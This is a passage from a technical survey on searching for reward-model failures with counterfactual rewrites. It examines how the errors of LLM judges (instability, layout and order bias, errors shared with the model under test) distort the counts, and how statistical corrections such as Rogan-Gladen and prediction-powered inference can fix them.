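Some searches change a response's quality on purpose, so they don't need to assume that the rewrite keeps the original's label. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use GPT-4o to rewrite responses along 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness and clarity. GPT-4o first picks out the words relevant to one attribute, then edits around them to make a preferred response worse or a rejected one better.

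The researchers call a rewrite a counterfactual if it flips the reward model's ranking and a semifactual if it does not, so the class depends on the reward model alone. This suits their purpose of explaining what the model responds to, but a flip is not necessarily a failure, because an edit that makes a response harmful should lower its rank.

Jiang and colleagues checked their rewrites by measuring how far they were from the originals and how often a pair produced flips both from rewriting the preferred response and from rewriting the rejected one. On a harmlessness dataset, this happened in 69% of pairs, compared with at most 26% for two other methods. These measurements show that the edits were local and affected the reward model, but they don't establish which response people would prefer. The researchers leave that to future work, in which people or a language model would label the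 new pairs.

The intended direction of an edit can reveal a likely reward-model error even when the ranking does not flip. In one example, a user asks about betting on dog fights and the preferred response avoids the question. GPT-4o rewrote that response to be disrespectful to the user, and its score rose. The ranking stayed the same, so a search that counts only reversals would miss this case. Calling it an error assumes that GPT-4o made the response worse, which a reader can check in one example but not across thousands.

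Pathmanathan and Huang used this method as a baseline for REFORM, but their comparison puts it at a disadvantage. They prompted the language model to make the preferred response worse than the rejected one, then graded the result partly on whether it still belonged to the preferred class. A model that follows this prompt well should score badly on that measure, so the baseline's poor results for preferred responses are weak evidence that REFORM preserves labels better.

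### Biases measured over many pairs

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for general habits of a reward model instead of individual failures. They define a bias as a feature of a response that the reward model likes and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. To measure it, they compare responses that have the feature with versions that don't:

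$$R(A) = \text{average of } \big[r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\big] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

$J(A)$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version with feature $A$, counting a tie as half. The judge compares the two versions directly, so the method doesn't need an original preference label or the assumption that a rewrite keeps it.

A language model proposes features after seeing responses and their rewards. Another model adds each feature to existing responses, changing as little else as possible. The search keeps the features on which the reward model and the judge disagree most, generates variations of them, and repeats. In one run, the search started from spelling mistakes and arrived at triple spaces between words. Adding these spaces raised the reward on average, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3%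 of comparisons.

Wang and colleagues checked the pairs more thoroughly than the other searches did:

- GPT-5 mini checked whether each rewrite contained the feature. Triple spaces went from 0% of responses to 99%, but long bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas only went from 30% to 77%.
- Models from three companies made separate rewrites, and the researchers compared the results, in case one rewriter's other habits were responsible for the effect.
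- GPT-5 mini graded how well each rewrite avoided unnecessary changes. Most received 9 or 10 out of 10.
- A language model tried to guess the feature from pairs of responses, and usually succeeded.

These checks test only whether the edit worked as intended. To decide whether the feature makes a response worse, the researchers relied on Claude and on a final manual check, which removed features people would not find undesirable. They don't report an agreement rate between Claude and human annotators. They argue that the choice of judge should matter little because the biases are clearly undesirable, and they print sample pairs for readers to inspect.

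Of the 17 features that passed the manual check, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but not the effect of a consistent preference that the judge has and people don't share. Since the search selects for disagreement between the two models, it can find the judge's biases as well as the reward model's.

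There is little doubt about which model is right on triple spaces, but other candidates are less clear. One was to suggest a mental health professional to a believer in a conspiracy theory if the topic was causing distress, and another was to add short explanations of technical terms to answers about the model's own consciousness. Some users would welcome either change, so a panel of people would have to compare the responses before anyone could call the reward model's preference a mistake.

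## What breaks when the oracle is a model

A model judge can check thousands of rewrites in the time a person needs to read a few. It can go wrong in four ways:

- It is unstable and gives different verdicts on the same text.
- It responds to something irrelevant, such as layout or the order of the responses.
- It shares errors with the reward model under test, or with the model that wrote the rewrites.
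- The search finds texts that fool it.

As with SANE's majority votes, asking again helps only with instability.

### Different verdicts on the same text

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open-weight models each judge the same texts three times with the same prompt and settings. In the MT-Bench task, a judge compares two chatbots' conversations and picks the better one or calls a tie. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. A judge with only two possible verdicts and the same uncertainty about every pair would produce that figure if it departed from its usual verdict about 15% of the time.

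People are inconsistent too, as the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Newer judges may be more consistent than the ones in this experiment. Qwen3 was more consistent than the older Llama 3.1 on MT-Bench and on a simpler task, deciding whether a summary contradicts its article.

On the summaries, a majority vote over three runs raised each model's accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched off random sampling, which makes a model repeat one answer. They report that this hurt accuracy, but the losses were at most 0.7 points, no more than the usual variation between runs. A better reason to leave sampling on is that repeated runs show which verdicts could easily have been different.

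A judge's verdict can also depend on the form of the question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes judges that compare two answers, with a tie as an option, and judges that score one answer alone. The two methods can give contradictory results. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cases in which the response with the lower score wins the direct comparison, and others in which a judge's comparisons form a cycle. Single scores can also be too coarse. When *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges, their ratings varied between samples and bunched near the top of the scale. That is another reason to have the judge compare the rewrite directly with its rival.

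### Layout, length and order

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested whether judges ignore what they should by having a language model alter texts with known labels. Some alterations added blank lines, spaces or indentation. Others paraphrased the text, made it longer, or rewrote it so that the opposite verdict became correct. The table shows how often four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) gave the expected verdict, on average. In PERSUADE, judges grade a school essay from 1 to 6, while in HarmBench and FORTRESS they mostly give a yes-or-no verdict on safety.

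| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout changed (average of three tests) | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Made longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Correct verdict reversed | | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Same text repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting hurt the judges' performance more than changes in wording. The HarmBench results support this, but on FORTRESS the judges did better with reformatted text than with paraphrases. On PERSUADE they did no better when the text was unchanged, so the low scores there are weak evidence about the effect of formatting. The measure also mixes accuracy with consistency, so a judge fails if it gives an essay the same wrong grade before and after someone indents it.

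The samples are also small, with 10 to 16 texts in most tests. A judge that gets 7 out of 10 right could have a true accuracy from about 40% to 89%.

The most worrying result for label preservation is that the judges missed half of the reversed verdicts on FORTRESS. A judge that misses a reversal will accept a rewrite whose original label no longer holds.

Two equally accurate judges can lean toward opposite errors. On a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that they broke a rule and 16 so that they complied. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly. Opus missed five violations and wrongly flagged one compliant record, while Gemini missed two violations and wrongly flagged four compliant records. If the violations were spoiled rewrites and the compliant records were sound ones, a judge like Opus would accept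 more spoiled rewrites, which would add false failures, and a judge like Gemini would reject more sound ones, which would hide real failures.

Order can change a verdict even when a judge has no strong preference for one position. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) damaged good responses, for example by cutting sentences or altering numbers, and had a small Qwen model compare each original with its damaged version in both orders. In English, the model picked the original in 81.5% of its choices, but only 63% of pairs got the same verdict in both orders. Moving the original from second place to first raised its win rate by 7 points, so the changes in verdict went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. In Swahili, only 48% of pairs got the same verdict in both orders.

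KC used ten originals per language and one judge, so these rates are rough. The method also assumes that damage always makes a response worse, but deleting "whales" from the ocean-animals answer did not make it worse.

### Errors in common

A judge can be stable, ignore layout and still be wrong about the same texts as the reward model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

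A preference judgment without ties has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The useful question is how often they are wrong about the same pairs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of shared mistakes that, for two options and definite answers, reduces to

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

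Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. Like kappa, the measure is 0 when the overlap equals what chance would produce.

Suppose a reward model and a judge each handle 900 of 1,000 valid rewrites correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about 10 rewrites, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ would be 0.82. If they are instead both right or both wrong in 94% of cases, $k$ is 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67, and they share 70 errors. The purpose of a search is to find the reward model's 100 errors, but the judge rejects 70 of those rewrites as invalid. The judge is therefore 90% accurate on valid rewrites overall, but 30% accurate on those that expose a failure.

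The overlap in this example is invented. Goel and colleagues studied language models answering exam questions, not reward models. Across 130 models, they found that mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

They also found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are similar to their own. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama). Across nine judges and 39 models, similarity still predicted the judges' scores after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65).

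A judge's bias can also depend on which other model it resembles. This extends the better-known problem of judges favouring their own answers (self-preference), which Mahbub and Feng tried to reduce. In a failure search, a judge that resembles the model that wrote the rewrites may be too lenient and accept rewrites that no longer keep their label, so the search reports false failures. A judge that resembles the reward model may reject valid rewrites, so the search misses real failures.

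A judge can also be too weak for the model it is checking. Kim and colleagues graded other models' answers against one model's answers and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. Similarly, when the judge is wrong, a reward model's correct ranking can count as a failure.

### The share of accepted failures that are real

Suppose a search flags 1,000 rewrites because the reward model's rankings contradict their presumed labels. The judge accepts 90% of the valid rewrites and 20% of the invalid ones. The share of accepted rewrites that are valid then depends on how many of the 1,000 were valid.

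| | 30% are valid | 10% are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and accepted (real failures) | 270 | 90 |
| Invalid but accepted (invented failures) | 140 | 180 |
| Valid but rejected (hidden failures) | 30 | 10 |
| Total accepted | 410 | 270 |
| Share of accepted failures that are real | 66% | 33% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but when fewer rewrites are valid, it has more invalid ones to accept by mistake. A judge that works well enough for a poor reward model may therefore be inadequate for a good one, which has fewer real failures to find.

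The errors partly cancel in the total. In the first column, the judge accepts 140 false failures and rejects 30 real ones, so it reports 410 failures instead of 300. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows where the total switches from too high to too low. With these error rates, it is too high if fewer than two-thirds of the flagged rewrites are real failures and too low if more are. At exactly two-thirds the total is correct, but about 67 of the accepted failures are false and 67 real ones are missing.

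### Correcting the count

Someone who knows the judge's error rates can use the number of rewrites it accepted to estimate how many actually kept their label. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Let $\theta$ be the true share of valid rewrites. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of valid rewrites it accepts, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of invalid ones it rejects. The share it accepts overall is

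$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\theta + (1 - q_0)$, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.41, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.8. The formula gives 0.21 / 0.70, which is the correct 30%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates valid from invalid rewrites. If the judge accepted both kinds equally often, J would be 0 and the verdicts would contain no information about $\theta$. A small J magnifies any error in the other numbers, because the formula divides by J.

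If the judge had accepted only 15% of the rewrites, the formula would give −7%. A negative result can come from chance, or it can mean that the error rates are wrong for these texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to comparisons between reviews of scientific papers, reports such results as zero. In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, so no correction could recover them.

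In practice, people have to label some rewrites to estimate the error rates, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where the judge checks $n$ rewrites and people label $m_1$ valid and $m_0$ invalid ones. Suppose the judge checks 1,000 flagged rewrites and people label a separate random sample of 200, of which 60 are valid and 140 are not. The estimate is then 30%, give or take about 9 percentage points. But the people's labels alone also give 30%, with a margin of about 6 points. The researcher would do better to ignore the judge.

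Lee and colleagues work out when this method beats human labels alone. Even with unlimited model verdicts and two classes of equal size, a judge that is equally accurate on both must be about 85% accurate. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough. The stronger judges came closer, and GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, so whether the method helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

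### Why measured error rates may not hold

A judge's error rates, measured once on ordinary rewrites, may not hold for every search. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of valid rewrites changes, as long as the judge's error rates on valid and on invalid rewrites stay the same. A search can break that condition because it changes which valid and invalid rewrites turn up, as well as how many.

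Take the judge that shares 70 of the reward model's 100 errors. It accepts 90% of ordinary valid rewrites but only 30% of the valid ones that a search flags. Of 300 valid and 700 invalid flagged rewrites, it accepts 90 and 140, or 23% in total. The correction, still using 90%, gives

$$\frac{0.23 - 0.20}{0.70} \approx 4\%$$

although the true share is 30%. The error can also go the other way. If the search turns up convincing but spoiled rewrites, and the judge accepts 40% of the invalid ones instead of 20%, the total rises to 55% and the corrected estimate to 50%.

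Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected estimate was closer to the truth, though it still put Gemma 13 points behind.

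A search that uses the judge's verdicts can do further damage. Suppose it makes small changes to each flagged rewrite until the judge accepts a version, up to ten times, without making any invalid rewrite valid. If the judge has a separate 20% chance of accepting each invalid version, it will accept at least one of the ten with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The judge will also accept nearly all the valid rewrites. If 30% were valid at the start, only about 32% of the accepted failures are real, so the judge has barely improved the share. Wrong acceptances rise less if the judge tends to repeat its verdict on similar versions, but a search can then find the kinds of text that the judge wrongly accepts.

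Text can also mislead a judge that was not used in the search, as Adv-RM's attacks may have misled Llama 405B. Estimating the error rate for a search therefore requires a random sample of what that search flagged.

### Second opinions and abstentions

Each common remedy deals with some of these faults and leaves others alone.

Bukharin and colleagues counted only preferences that held in both orders, which removes verdicts that depend on position. This filter can also remove a lot of data. With KC's judge, it would have removed 37% of the English pairs. Researchers who treat those pairs as rejections also lose some real failures.

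An independent judge should come from a different company than both the reward model and the model that writes the rewrites. This helps with the errors that Kim and colleagues found models from the same company share, but accurate models from different companies still share errors too. Independence from the training data can also matter, as *Truth or Twist?* found for judges without fine-tuning.

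A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each 80% accurate reach the right majority verdict 89.6% of the time. If three judges with the same individual accuracy are all wrong together on 10% of texts and make their remaining errors independently, the majority is right only about 87% of the time, and adding more judges of this kind could not raise it above 90%. On AgentHarm, the best panel of three that Dev and colleagues found was 90.6% accurate, the same as the best single judges.

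A stricter voting rule that required all three judges to accept a rewrite would reduce invented failures but increase hidden ones.

Judges can also abstain and pass the cases they are unsure about to people. An abstention, unlike a tie, leaves the case undecided. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that leaving abstentions out of the count is risky, because they may be related to what the researcher is measuring. For example, if a judge abstains on 150 of 300 valid rewrites because they look odd, but on only 100 of 700 invalid ones, the share of valid rewrites falls from 30% in the full set to 20% in what remains. People need to label at least a sample of the abstentions.

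### Combining human and model labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human labels to correct a large number of model verdicts. Unlike the correction with borrowed error rates, it measures the judge's bias directly on the texts in question:

1. The judge checks 1,000 flagged rewrites and accepts 41%.
2. People and the judge both check a separate random sample of 200 from the same search. The people accept 60 (30%) and the judge accepts 82 (41%).
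3. The judge's share is 11 points too high in the sample, so the researcher subtracts 11 points from 41% and gets 30%.

In real data the judge's share will differ somewhat between the two samples, and a poor judge can add more noise than information. A refined version therefore gives the judge a weight, $\lambda$, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human share} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's share of the 1,000} - \text{judge's share of the 200})$$

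If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, the best weight is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.5, which reduces the margin of error from 6.4 points with human labels alone to 5.1 points.

That is a modest gain, and Dorner and colleagues prove that there is a limit to it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Even with unlimited model verdicts, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

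$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

times their number, assuming that the people label a random sample. For the judge in the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.43 and the limit is 1.74, so 200 human labels could be worth at most about 350.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the limit is at most 2 when a judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the accuracy of the model it evaluates, so a researcher would still need at least half as many human labels as without the judge. In tests on two benchmarks, savings exceeded a factor of 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This may be the case for spotting a missing animal in a list, but probably not for choosing between two good essays.

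This work is necessary even when the agreement rate is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with people 90% of the time and still misstate a model's score by 10 points in either direction, depending on whether its errors cancel.

Prediction-powered inference also did better in Fiedler's biology example. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

People have to label the small sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges for self-improving agents, human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model's labels. All its judges and agents also come from one model family, so they may share errors that this comparison can't reveal.

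### Retraining on the judge's labels

Even with a corrected count, the researcher doesn't know which labels are wrong. In the example where 30% of the flagged rewrites are valid, the researcher can learn that about 300 of the 1,000 are real failures, but not which 140 of the 410 accepted ones are invented. If all 410 go into the reward model's training data, 34% of the new labels are wrong. That share rises to 67% if only 10% of the flagged rewrites are valid.

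A judge model's mistakes are not random, so they can do more harm than the same number of random errors. Adding 10% more data with a third of its labels wrong makes about 3% of all training labels wrong, and Wenbin Wu found that randomly swapping 10% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than a point. But if the judge overlooks gibberish in the middle of long responses, the wrong labels will all be on such responses, and the reward model can learn to overlook gibberish too. Testing the retrained model with the same judge would then show an improvement.

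Errors that the judge shares with the reward model do a different kind of harm, because they lead the judge to discard the examples that the reward model most needs. Goel and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained stronger language models on labels from weaker ones. The students improved by 7.4 points on average and overtook their teachers, so imperfect labels can still be useful. But the students gained less on tasks where they and their teachers made similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy.

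A judge may be more useful for retraining as a first filter than as the final authority. In the example, people would read the 410 accepted rewrites instead of all 1,000, and could remove the 140 spoiled ones before training. They would still miss the 30 valid rewrites the judge rejected, or 210 of the 300 valid rewrites if the judge shared the reward model's errors as heavily as in the earlier example. To find those, people would also have to read a random sample of the rejected rewrites.
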